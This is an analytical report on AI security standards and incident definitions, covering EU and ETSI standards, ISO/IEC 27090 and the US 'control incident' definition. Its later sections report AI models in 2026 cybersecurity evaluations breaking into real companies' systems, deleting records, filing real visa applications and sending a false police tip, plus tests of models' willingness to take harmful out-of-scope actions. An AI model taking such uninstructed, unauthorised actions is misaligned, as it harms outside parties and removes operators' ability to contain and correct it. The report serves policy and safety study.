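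A table of attacks in the survey illustrated the narrow reading. It listed theft of models and training data under confidentiality, evasion and poisoning under integrity, and inputs that overload a model under availability. Every attack in the table fitted one of these three characteristics. However, the attacks were selected examples, and the survey treated the malicious use of AI as a separate subject, so the bypassed safeguards that led NIST to add misuse never came up.

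On the narrow reading, existing standards already covered part of the problem. AI is "in its essence software", so general standards for information security and quality management apply to it if someone explains how. For example, a quality standard might contain good measures against data manipulation, but a developer looking for help with data poisoning might not realise that they apply. The remedy is guidance, which takes much less work than a new standard.

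Bezombes and colleagues noted that certificates for information security and quality management cover an organisation rather than a particular system. A supplier could therefore hold both and still sell a hospital a model that a slightly altered scan can fool. They also noted that existing standards did not fully address how to trace data and AI components through their life cycles, and that some research, such as work on measuring resistance to adversarial inputs, was not yet mature enough to standardise.

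Machine learning models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of an attack. The survey suggests that users who know a model's normal error rates could watch for unusual ones. One such measure is

recall = tumours the model finds / tumours present

If a hospital's model normally finds 900 of every 1,000 tumours, its recall is 90%. The staff would probably notice if an attack ruined the model and cut recall to, say, 60%, but nobody would notice a drop to 89.9% from an attack that hid one patient's tumour. Bezombes and colleagues accept that the check works better against large-scale attacks than against specific ones.

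The survey's case for the broad reading is that trustworthiness and security depend on each other. A person overseeing a system may be the first to notice that an attack has changed its behaviour, and records of where data came from help to find the poisoned part. Logs used for oversight, in turn, may contain sensitive information and need protection. The survey treats oversight and traceability as qualities that "support and complement" cybersecurity, and doesn't propose adding them to the triad.

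Traceability is easier to describe as a control than robustness is. A hospital with no record of where its training scans came from lacks one way of finding an attack. But if an attacker alters a scan and the model misses the tumour, the hospital has lost robustness, the property it needed to protect. A committee could reasonably treat traceability as a control and still want robustness to be a characteristic with its own pass mark.

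Standards covered the broad reading of security much less well. Committees were working on trustworthiness but had produced few requirements or metrics, and some of their standards gave assessors no way to check compliance. Some trustworthiness features overlap, and others can conflict. For example, openness about how a system works can help an attacker.

Bezombes and colleagues also worried about how the work was divided between two joint committees of CEN and CENELEC. JTC 13 covered cybersecurity and data protection and worked on the narrow reading, while JTC 21 covered AI and so dealt with the broad one. If both wrote standards for robustness, a company might have to satisfy two definitions of it. The survey called this "inefficient and even counterproductive" and recommended formal links between cybersecurity and AI committees.

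### A list of attacks written into law

CEN-CENELEC's AI committee, JTC 21, wrote the standard that followed, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282). The May 2026 draft bases its definition of an incident on confidentiality, integrity and availability. It came from a working group called "Joint standardization on cybersecurity for AI systems", so CEN-CENELEC evidently wanted to bring the two fields together.

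It is meant to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. In the draft Act, these were mainly safety components of products that need an outside assessment, and stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes such as border control or running critical infrastructure. Bezombes and colleagues pointed out that security specialists usually assess risk by rating the likelihood and impact of an attack on any system, whereas the Act applies its cybersecurity requirement only to systems whose purpose makes them high-risk.

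Lawmakers had already chosen most of the threats. The draft Act named data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, and called for measures to "prevent and control for" them. The final Article 15(5) adds confidentiality attacks and model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model or its ready-made parts. It also calls for measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks. CEN-CENELEC repeats all five threats in the scope of its standard and gives each its own part of the clause on measures.

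Four of the five threats are attacks. The fifth, a model flaw, is a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation. CEN-CENELEC notes that flaws "exist independently of external attacks", although its definition covers only a flaw "that is exploited". A developer who finds a weakness before any attacker does would presumably want to fix it, but could argue that under this definition it isn't yet a model flaw.

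### Where the draft's definitions part company

CEN-CENELEC ties its definition of an incident to confidentiality, integrity and availability, but it defines "cybersecurity for AI systems" more broadly. Cybersecurity consists of the activities that make a system resilient against attempts by malicious third parties to "alter its use, behaviour, performance or compromise its security properties". The "or" suggests that someone can alter a system's behaviour without compromising any security property.

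The incident definition is broader in one respect, because it doesn't require an attacker. Each definition therefore covers cases that the other excludes, as the table shows for an invented hospital whose AI system flags scans and drafts reports.

| Event | Does it fall under "cybersecurity for AI systems"? | Is it an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider poisons the training scans | yes | yes, a loss of integrity |
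| An outsider gets the system to write scam emails | yes, because this alters its use | only on a broad reading of integrity |
| A technician deletes the model by mistake | no, because nobody attacked it | yes, a loss of availability |
| The supplier's update makes the model miss more tumours | no | yes, if "accuracy" includes the accuracy of the model's answers |

The scam emails matter most here. The hospital's supplier must make the system resist such attempts, but a successful one could be missing from both the incident log and the risk assessment.

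A committee could close this gap without adding a fourth property by including "use, behaviour or performance" in the definition of an incident. CEN-CENELEC already applies integrity a little more broadly when it notes that model poisoning affects the integrity "of the AI model itself". But it keeps ISO's definition of integrity, which fits neither the scam emails nor other misuse well.

Two smaller inconsistencies in the draft's wording could also cause disputes. The first is that the definition refers to "malicious" third parties and the introduction to "unauthorized" ones. A researcher who probes the hospital's system without permission in order to warn it is unauthorised but not malicious, and a radiologist who sabotages the system may not be a third party, despite acting maliciously. The second is that the introduction focuses on harm to people, while a note on cybersecurity risk, based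 on ISO/IEC 27000, refers to harm "to an organization".

### From circumstances to tests

The main clauses of the draft follow a fixed order, and the table applies them to the same hospital system. The steps come from CEN-CENELEC, and the entries in the second column are illustrative.

| Step | For a model that flags scans |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Twelve clinics send in scans, and a radiologist checks those that the model flags |
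| Assets | Training scans, model weights, settings |
| Vulnerabilities | The supplier cannot say where 5% of the training scans came from |
| Threats | Someone slips mislabelled scans into that 5% |
| Risks | The model misses tumours, which the supplier judges unacceptable |
| Measures | See below |
| Tests | Testers poison a copy of the data and see whether the defences catch it |
| Documentation | The supplier records each step and writes instructions for use |

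For each class of attack, CEN-CENELEC sorts the measures under "prevent", "detect", "respond", "resolve" and "control". Against poisoning, the supplier could prevent some attacks by accepting scans only from known clinics, and detect others by looking for scans whose labels don't match those of similar scans. If it found poisoned scans, it could respond by withdrawing the model and resolve the problem by retraining without them. To control the damage in the meantime, the hospital could have a second radiologist read every scan. With these headings, a company that has only tried to prevent an attack can see that it has no plan for when prevention fails.

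Under CEN-CENELEC's method, suppliers first examine the system's situation and weak points, and only then consider which risks matter, so harm comes in fairly late. ISO/SAE's method for vehicles, by contrast, ties every asset to possible damage. CEN-CENELEC's order makes a supplier less likely to overlook a familiar attack, but more likely to overlook a harm that no familiar attack causes.

One definition in the CEN-CENELEC draft does start from harm. It defines "exposure-restricted data" as data that represents "an unacceptable risk when exposed to unauthorized parties", rather than listing types of data such as medical records or passwords. Nuclear engineers define a critical characteristic in a similar way, but the draft's definition applies only to confidentiality.

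The clause on testing has a heading for the attacker's knowledge, which can decide whether a system passes. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which tiny changes to a scan will mislead it, while one who can only submit scans and read the answers has to find them by trial and error. A supplier that tests only against the second kind of attacker could get a much better result for the same model. Another heading covers acceptance criteria. Without such criteria, a tester who fools the model on 3 scans out of 1,000 can't tell whether it passes.

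CEN-CENELEC accepts that not every technique will be available for every kind of system. A provider (roughly, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) may use alternative measures if it justifies them in its technical documentation. This is realistic because defences against adversarial inputs are still developing, but two companies could follow the same standard and end up with quite different protection.

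### What the draft leaves to others, and when it will apply

CEN-CENELEC confines the draft to risks that are specific to AI. Other standards cover conventional security, such as protecting the servers that a model runs on, as well as data governance, human oversight and fundamental rights. Companies are to feed the draft's results into the overall risk management system that they need for the AI system anyway, rather than set up a separate one.

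This division of labour avoids the duplicate definitions that Bezombes and colleagues feared, but someone has to check for gaps between the standards. Suppose an attacker delays the alert that prompts an operator to halt a system. One standard covers the operator's stop button, another covers the network that carries the alert, and prEN 18282 covers the model. A company could comply with all three without anyone testing whether the operator can stop the system in time during an attack.

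CEN-CENELEC sent the draft to its members for enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, and plans to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. It warns that nobody may refer to the draft as a European Standard. Even after publication, the standard won't be a harmonised standard until the EU cites it in the Official Journal.

The delay would have mattered more under the original timetable, in which most duties for high-risk systems began in August 2026. An amendment to the AI Act has since postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). If CEN-CENELEC keeps to its date, companies will have the finished text almost eleven months before the first deadline.

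### The British route through provisions

Britain took a different approach, and its text became a European standard sooner. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and has thirteen principles in five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle has provisions, most of which specify who has to act. A provision with "shall" is a requirement for anyone who follows the code, and one with "should" is a recommendation.

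The government took the code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, partly because ETSI works quickly and doesn't charge for its standards. ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification based on the code in April 2025, less than three months after the government published it, and counted 72 "trackable principles" within the thirteen main principles. ETSI then developed the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which it adopted on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. The standard also builds on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a summary by the industry association techUK.

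The ETSI standard covers any AI system intended for deployment, whether or not it is high-risk. However, the Estonian standards body's entry for it lists no EU law that it supports, so following the standard doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

ETSI's baseline doesn't define confidentiality, integrity or availability. It doesn't need these terms because its provisions describe actions. ETSI does use the three properties in its *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), which groups attackers' goals by them. The examples in the table are all requirements, and the last column is an inference about which property each one mainly serves.

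| Phase | Requirement | Property it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs | all three in the triad |
| Development | Publish hashes of model components, so that others can check them | authenticity |
| Deployment | Tell users about the system's limits and the ways it might fail | transparency |
| Maintenance | Log what the system and its users do | accountability |
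| End of life | Delete data and settings securely | confidentiality |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A hospital that compares its model's hash with the developer's can tell whether it has the genuine version. ETSI could include this check in its baseline without a committee first having to agree whether authenticity is part of integrity. The baseline is therefore good evidence that a standard can require useful controls without naming the properties they protect.

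That approach becomes difficult when a requirement could refer to several qualities. ETSI requires developers and operators to ensure that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". A model that reads medical scans could withstand an attack by continuing to run, by giving the right answer, or by refusing to answer and alerting a radiologist. Those are three different qualities, and a tester can't check the requirement without knowing which one the hospital needs. ETSI has a separate specification on assessing conformance, but someone still has to specify which quality to test.

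ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers and operators build in the capability for human oversight. But if a company relies on oversight to control a risk, it must design, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. For example, a developer that relies on a radiologist to check a model's output can't give the radiologist only four seconds per scan and no way to see what the model looked at.

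The ETSI standard would be less help to a hospital whose supplier replaces the model overnight. As the operator, the hospital must tell users before it updates a model. The developer must tell the hospital about security updates, but the standard only recommends that the developer help it evaluate other changes. The standard also recommends, but does not require, retesting after a major update. If the supplier swaps the model to save money and the new one misses more tumours, the supplier may not have broken any requirement.

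Patients don't fit easily into ETSI's list of the people involved either. The standard defines "affected entities" as individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on them. The UK code has the same wording. A patient whose scan the model analyses is directly affected, and isn't an end-user because the hospital is the user. Read literally, the definitions leave out the patient, who has the most to lose. The drafters presumably meant to add people whom AI affects indirectly.

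### What the consultation measured

The UK government consulted the public on a draft of the code from 15 May to 9 August 2024, and published the results in *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). It received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question about the plan to write a voluntary code and turn it into a global standard, 80% supported the plan and 11% opposed it. Support for the draft's twelve principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

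These figures are high, but the questions made agreement easy. Respondents considered one principle at a time and didn't have to rank them or give one up for another. Few people who care about AI security would oppose securing the supply chain. The results show that the principles were acceptable to people who chose to respond, which matters for a voluntary code, but they provide little evidence about whether the list was complete.

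When asked whether any principles or provisions were missing, 50% of 100 respondents said yes and 30% said no. Suggested additions included ethics, data security and the end of a system's life. The UK government added end of life as the thirteenth principle. It turned down the proposals on ethics, bias and safety because other parts of the department dealt with those subjects. It also replaced "safety" with "security" in one provision to make the scope clearer.

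So the government excluded these subjects because of how it had divided its work, without deciding whether their loss could be a security failure. This may have been practical, since a code that covered everything might never have reached ETSI. But a standards body that later adopts the list also adopts limits that suited one British ministry.

Of 107 respondents, 45% (which the government described as a majority) thought the draft was detailed enough, while 32% disagreed. The government responded with a separate implementation guide and kept the code short.

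### ISO/IEC 27090

The international standard took longer. ISO/IEC's information security committee, SC 27, began work on it in 2022 and published it on 14 October 2026 as ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*. It describes threats, their consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate them, for organisations of any size that develop or use AI.

IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a practitioner's commentary, counts at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. About a page on each describes the threat, what an attack could lead to and how to deal with it. An annex matches attacks to assets and to stages of a system's life, so a team about to train a model can look up what to worry about first.

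CEN-CENELEC adapted its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090. It extended the definition of data poisoning to include data that a model looks up while it is running, so a false page in a hospital's reference library could count. Shared definitions help companies that sell in several countries, and they were the first recommendation in Bezombes and colleagues' survey.

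According to IsecT, the standard deals mainly with deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely disregards accidents, design flaws and insiders. It also takes the viewpoint of the system's owner, so it offers little to third parties, such as people targeted by spammers who use AI. This is one critic's judgement, but the changes in the standard's title also suggest a focus on attacks. In 2023 the project was about "threats and failures" in AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for addressing security threats to artificial intelligence systems* (2025), the draft released for comment, dropped "failures" from the English title, and the published version has "compromises" instead.

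### When a loss is not on the list

The main advantage of a threat list is that people can act on it. A tester with a copy of the training data can carry out a poisoning attack and report the result, whereas a tester asked to check that a system is "trustworthy" would first have to find out what the customer meant. A list also makes it harder for a company to ignore an attack that is well known in its field.

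But these lists become outdated quickly. ENISA's 2023 table of examples doesn't mention prompt injection. Three years later, CEN-CENELEC's draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but neither is one of the five classes in Article 15(5). The draft covers threats related to generative AI under a separate heading, in about one page, compared with about eleven for the five classes. A practitioner's blog post, IsecT's *AI security standard 27090*, notes that work on ISO/IEC 27090 began the year ChatGPT appeared and that a lot has happened since.

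Writing a list of threats into law makes it even harder to update, but Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act leaves some flexibility. It requires measures against the attacks it names "where appropriate" and doesn't limit companies to those attacks. A committee can therefore add new threats to the standard without waiting for Parliament, as CEN-CENELEC did with generative AI.

Like NIST's taxonomy, prEN 18282 does little to address losses that no attacker caused. If a supplier's new model missed more tumours, the standard's poisoning and adversarial tests would not be designed to detect the cause. Supporters of the design can reply that other standards for the AI Act deal with accuracy and quality management, and that a security standard shouldn't try to do everything. That defence is fair if the other standards do cover the loss. It is weaker when a buyer relies on the security standard alone,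 or when a system isn't high-risk and so doesn't have to meet the others.

ETSI handles this case better because some of its provisions concern what a system does, whatever the cause. It advises operators to analyse their logs to make sure that models "continue to produce desired outputs", and gives data drift, a gradual change in the inputs, as one reason they might not. Drift could happen, for instance, because the clinics have bought new scanners. A hospital that followed this advice would have a good chance of noticing the worse model, whether the cause was an attacker, a careless supplier or a new scanner. But the provision is only a recommendation, so a hospital could skip it and still meet every requirement in the standard.

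## The US definition of incidents caused by an AI agent with no attacker

ETSI's advice that operators analyse their logs is one of the few provisions in the European standards that could catch a failure with no attacker behind it. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, went further and defined one kind of failure in which an AI agent does something that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to do. Their guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

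### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these to define the agent's task or to ensure human oversight. The policies can be "explicit or implicit", so the operator need not have written down every prohibition. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. The agencies do not define "significant", and they leave severity scores for future work.

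"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. If an agent obeys an instruction that an attacker hid in a document, the agencies treat its action as instructed, and therefore not as the primary cause of a control incident. They apply the same rule to a model with an intentional backdoor, meaning that someone built it to misbehave when it receives a secret signal.

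A footnote compares this definition with the statutory one for cybersecurity incidents, which is based partly on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The agencies define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, information or a computer system. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without authorisation can cause both. But the two are "not coextensive", because an agent that moves machinery, contacts outsiders or spends money without permission may cause only a control incident. The table applies both definitions to a fictitious retailer whose agent schedules payments.

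| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident under the statute? |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent pays the fraudster | no, because an adversary directed it | yes |
| The agent raises its own payment limit to clear a backlog | yes | yes, because it changed a setting without authority |
| The agent emails a supplier to cancel a contract, which is outside its task | yes | only if this violates a law or policy |
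| The agent misreads an invoice and overpays, within its limit | no, because it got around no control | probably not |

The new definition therefore excludes ordinary mistakes. It also excludes the case of the hospital's replacement model that misses more tumours, because the model performs its task worse but does not exceed it.

The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one. An unintended internet connection in a test environment would probably be a near-miss if the agent never used it.

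### What the outside companies lost

Several AI developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In these evaluations, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's computer. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents, and Anthropic later added a fourth. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reported that Meta confirmed one in August. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reported that Google confirmed three in September. All of these incidents involved tests by the evaluation company Irregular.

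| Developer and model | What happened to outsiders | Property they lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | The model downloaded user data in bulk from one company and deleted records | confidentiality and integrity, and availability if there was no backup |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Fifteen systems ran the model's harmful code, and one company lost credentials | integrity and confidentiality |
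| Anthropic, internal research model | The model entered accounts unrelated to the exercise, then stopped | confidentiality |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | The model broke into third parties' systems | at least confidentiality |
| Meta, Muse Spark | The model reportedly altered a company's internal environment | integrity |
| Google, Gemini | The model entered three companies' protected systems | confidentiality |

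The triad covers all of these losses. Google's is the least obvious, because Gemini reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). But confidentiality can be lost before anyone takes information, because ISO defines it as not making information available to unauthorised entities, and the American definition covers preserving restrictions on access. The evidence for Meta's integrity loss is weaker, because it comes from unnamed sources in a news report. Meta confirmed only that its model had exploited a weakness in another company's service.

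### What went wrong on the operator's side

Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew this until July, although the earliest of the four incidents happened in January. Checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards.

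Nothing in Anthropic's accounts suggests that the company itself lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. It ran the evaluations on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. An agency rating such a test environment under FIPS 199 could reasonably rate all three properties low, because everything inside is made up, and the overall rating would then be low. Anthropic now thinks this way of judging risk has to change, because an advanced agent can be a substantial threat even where it has no sensitive information to steal.

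Anthropic lost the ability to keep its agents within their task, and to notice and stop them when they left it. Being able to notice and stop them is close to what ISO/IEC calls intervenability. In the January incident, even the model was unable to abort its task, and it then broke into other systems.

The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, so a log kept only by the targets would have been empty. The operator had transcripts of everything its models did. This is a good reason to define some incidents from the source's side, though the operator can still miss incidents if it searches the wrong transcripts. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January incident. A later search of about 481 million found no other cases as severe.

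Defining incidents this way doesn't by itself help the victims. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves them "dangerously exposed". The statutory definition still applies to an intrusion, but a company that hasn't noticed the intrusion depends on the operator to report it.

### Do these cases meet the definition?

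The intrusions probably qualify as control incidents, even though Anthropic had instructed its models to break into a computer and had not put any system off limits. An operator could argue that it had directed the attack and that the model merely chose the wrong target, but nobody directed the models at real companies, and a rule against attacking outsiders is surely implicit in such an exercise. NIST, NSA and CISA also list exploiting a "misconfiguration introduced by human error" among their examples of control incidents.

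Without the word "implicit", an operator that set fewer rules would have fewer control incidents to record, much as NIST's definition of misuse can favour developers that set few restrictions. However, operators may disagree about which unstated rules a reasonable agent should have inferred.

Operators can apply the definition without establishing what a model believed. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, because the models had said they thought they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had acted recklessly and been too ready to dismiss evidence that they weren't in a simulation. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. Google did not consider its incidents misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real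 companies in security test* (2026). Under the agencies' definition, both companies could log a control incident without deciding whether the models were misaligned.

A control incident does not require a configuration error either. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

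*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that shows the difference between the two definitions more clearly than any of the intrusions. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model submitted the real form on a State Department website, filing 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. This looks like a control incident without a conventional intrusion. The main problem was that the model had left its practice environment. A supporter of the triad could class the applications as inaccurate information and so as a loss of integrity, but recording the incident that way would leave this out.

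In another case that Hoefer describes, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

### The gaps that NIST's workshop found

When NIST held its workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, at least two of the intrusions had already happened, but nobody had reported them. NIST's announcement of the workshop had described a "new class of incidents" in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk", so the distinction was already in use.

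Existing guidance was mostly about AI systems as targets. Nelson (2026), a computer scientist at NIST, told the workshop in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that NIST's incident response guideline, SP 800-61, is for cybersecurity incidents. An AI system that is a "victim or target" fits the working definition of such an incident. Nelson listed deceiving people as a separate role for AI.

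In November, NIST published the workshop's findings as IR 8621. The main areas it identified for future work were updating SP 800-61 and possibly creating new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. It also listed monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. The findings reflect participants' views, and NIST did not measure how often existing practice fails. But the 2026 incidents support at least two of these findings. Anthropic's first search missed relevant transcripts, and Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access.

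NIST staff proposed two strands of work at the workshop, one on attacks against AI and the other on misuse and malfunction. The slides' examples of malfunction include hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and encouraging users' delusions. A chatbot can do either without bypassing any control, so the October definition covers only part of the second strand.

### Does the existing law already cover this?

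The U.S. Code also counts violations of law or policy as incidents, so an event can qualify even if no confidentiality, integrity or availability is lost. An agent that exceeds its task will often have committed such a violation. An agency that wants its staff to log these cases could write a policy that confines agents to their tasks, without adding a new category.

Some security specialists also doubt that the events are new. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, called a similar breach by OpenAI's models "more of a containment story than an attacker story". He concluded from both that breach and Anthropic's disclosure that the cybersecurity fundamentals of the past three decades still determine the outcome.

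The legal argument is largely right for an organisation with thorough policies. The agencies quote the policy clause in full in a footnote but don't explain why it wouldn't cover their examples. An unauthorised payment usually violates some policy, even if no computer system is compromised. The claim that the two types are "not coextensive" is much easier to defend when applied only to the part of the statute that refers to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

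The argument is weaker where the policy is only implicit, since the statute doesn't mention implicit policies and Anthropic's prompts had set no limits. A count of policy violations would also be of little use for studying agents, because the term covers both an employee who shares a password and an agent that breaks into three companies. This problem matters more now that the White House has told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and, according to Hoefer, has put an official in charge of designing the reporting process. A separate incident type would make the relevant reports easier to find and compare.

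### A new incident type without a new characteristic

NIST, NSA and CISA named a new incident type, which affects what organisations log and report after something has gone wrong. A new security characteristic would affect what buyers can specify and testers can check beforehand, but the agencies did not change the three properties in the statute or add a rating to FIPS 199. A system could therefore have a serious control incident and still have a low security category.

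The definition suggests one possible characteristic, controllability, which is the degree to which people can direct, limit or stop a system. The operator's measures are meant to keep the agent within its task and to ensure that people can oversee it, and controllability covers both purposes. But an agent can satisfy one without the other. The retailer's agent could schedule every payment correctly after switching off the log its supervisor relies on, or it could exceed its task in full view of a supervisor who stops it at once. A committee would have to decide whether to specify one characteristic or two.

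Anthropic's later experiments suggest that developers can measure at least the first. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says that uncertainty about the test setup makes it hard to know how worrying the 30% figure is, and its earlier pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. A standard that made controllability a characteristic would need a more reliable test and a maximum acceptable failure rate. The agencies didn't need either one to define an incident, which may be partly why they could publish their definition about three months after the first disclosures.

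## Whether confidentiality, integrity and availability can cover the AI cases

NIST, NSA and CISA could keep confidentiality, integrity and availability unchanged because they were only defining an incident. A committee that writes requirements for AI systems has to decide whether those three properties are enough. Several researchers think they are, or nearly are.

### The argument for keeping the triad

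The argument that confidentiality, integrity and availability can cover the AI cases combines three claims: every loss involving AI is a loss to some asset, every such loss is a loss of one of these three properties, and a vocabulary people already share is worth more than a more precise one.

The claim about assets is hard to refute, because an asset is anything worth protecting, including model weights, a hospital's scans and a retailer's bank balance. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) stretches the term further and treats human oversight as something attackers may target. Its list of assets includes the triad and the overseers' ability to understand how the AI works.

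But a claim this broad is almost true by definition. If a scammer uses a chatbot to help empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner loses an asset that was never part of the AI system. Calling this a loss of availability, because the owner can no longer use the money, would make every burglary an availability incident too. The claim is useful in a standard only if "asset" means something that belongs to the system or its operator, and then it doesn't cover the pensioner's loss.

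The argument that three properties are enough is that information can go wrong in three ways. It can reach people who shouldn't have it, be inaccurate, or fail to reach people who need it. It is hard to think of a fourth way, although Parker proposed several. The argument also extends to actions, up to a point. An AI agent pays a supplier by sending a message to a bank, so a bad payment can be described as a bad message.

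In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious use of the triad. They want to prove claims about the security of AI agents, as cryptographers do for ciphers. They conclude that the triad seems to be "still the most meaningful notion" for both the safety and the security of AI. They define integrity broadly, to include preventing incorrect or unreliable answers as well as answers that someone has tampered with.

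Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, give the triad a smaller job. For them, safety means preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, and security means protecting the system against malicious outsiders. They use the triad only for security, where they say it covers the major aspects, and list two further properties that practitioners may add if they wish:

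- *Auditability* means that people can properly check what an AI system does. The owner of a model should be able to detect misuse, for example, even if the user hides it by writing requests in a cipher.
- *Detectability of AI-generated content* means that people can tell that a machine produced a text or image. Qi and colleagues say this could count as data integrity, but the data at risk belongs to other systems, such as the inbox that receives a fake email.

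Qi and colleagues list few extra security characteristics, partly because they put so much under safety. Their safety problems include robustness to unfamiliar conditions, interpretability and "controllable autonomy", which covers people's ability to shut a system down. They insist that risk management address both safety and security, so a committee that borrowed only their security list would leave out the safety half of what they recommend.

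### Is the vocabulary really shared?

An advantage of keeping to confidentiality, integrity and availability is that auditors, insurers and engineers already know the terms, and existing contracts and laws use them. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, offer some evidence that people can describe AI incidents consistently with a common scheme. They built a reporting form on established definitions, including ISO's for the three properties, and ETSI has chosen the form as the basis for a standard. When three of them separately tagged the same five incidents, the overlap between their tags averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was lower, at about 0.55.

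This is weak support for the triad itself, because the form covers much more than the three properties and the coders had helped to write it. Their account of the definitions also shows how loosely people agree on them. They attribute to ISO/IEC 27000 a definition of security with six properties, the triad plus accountability, authenticity and reliability, but the 2018 edition they cite defines information security by the three in the triad.

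The better argument for the shared vocabulary of confidentiality, integrity and availability is that the proposed alternatives differ from one another. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) adds trust and autonomy to the triad. The security company NVISO, in *How AI forces us to expand our thinking about basic cybersecurity concepts*, adds transparency, traceability and non-repudiation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds authenticity, non-repudiation and accountability. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds "contextual security", meaning that an agent's actions match what its user wants and are free from an attacker's influence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) leaves the triad as it is and makes security one of six dimensions of trustworthiness.

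In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a review of 66 studies, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) extend the triad furthest. They call confidentiality, integrity and availability fundamental but divide integrity into four kinds, which concern an agent's goals, its stored knowledge, its actions, and whom it trusts. They also add oversight and accountability, and physical safety for agents that act on the physical world.

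No two of these lists match, so a committee that dropped the triad would have no agreed replacement. The lists do overlap in one place, since Baek and colleagues, NVISO, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* and Qi and colleagues, who list auditability, all call for some way to trace what a system did. This agreement is notable, though these writers draw on the same literature and NVISO sells security services.

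### The words change when people apply them to models

People may use the same three words and mean different things by them. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), all then at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, use "connectionist" AI to mean systems such as neural networks, which learn from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. In a footnote to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, they note that research on these systems uses "availability" and "integrity" in senses that differ to some extent from the usual ones. They explain that common attacks on availability result from "a large-scale violation of integrity" in the system's output.

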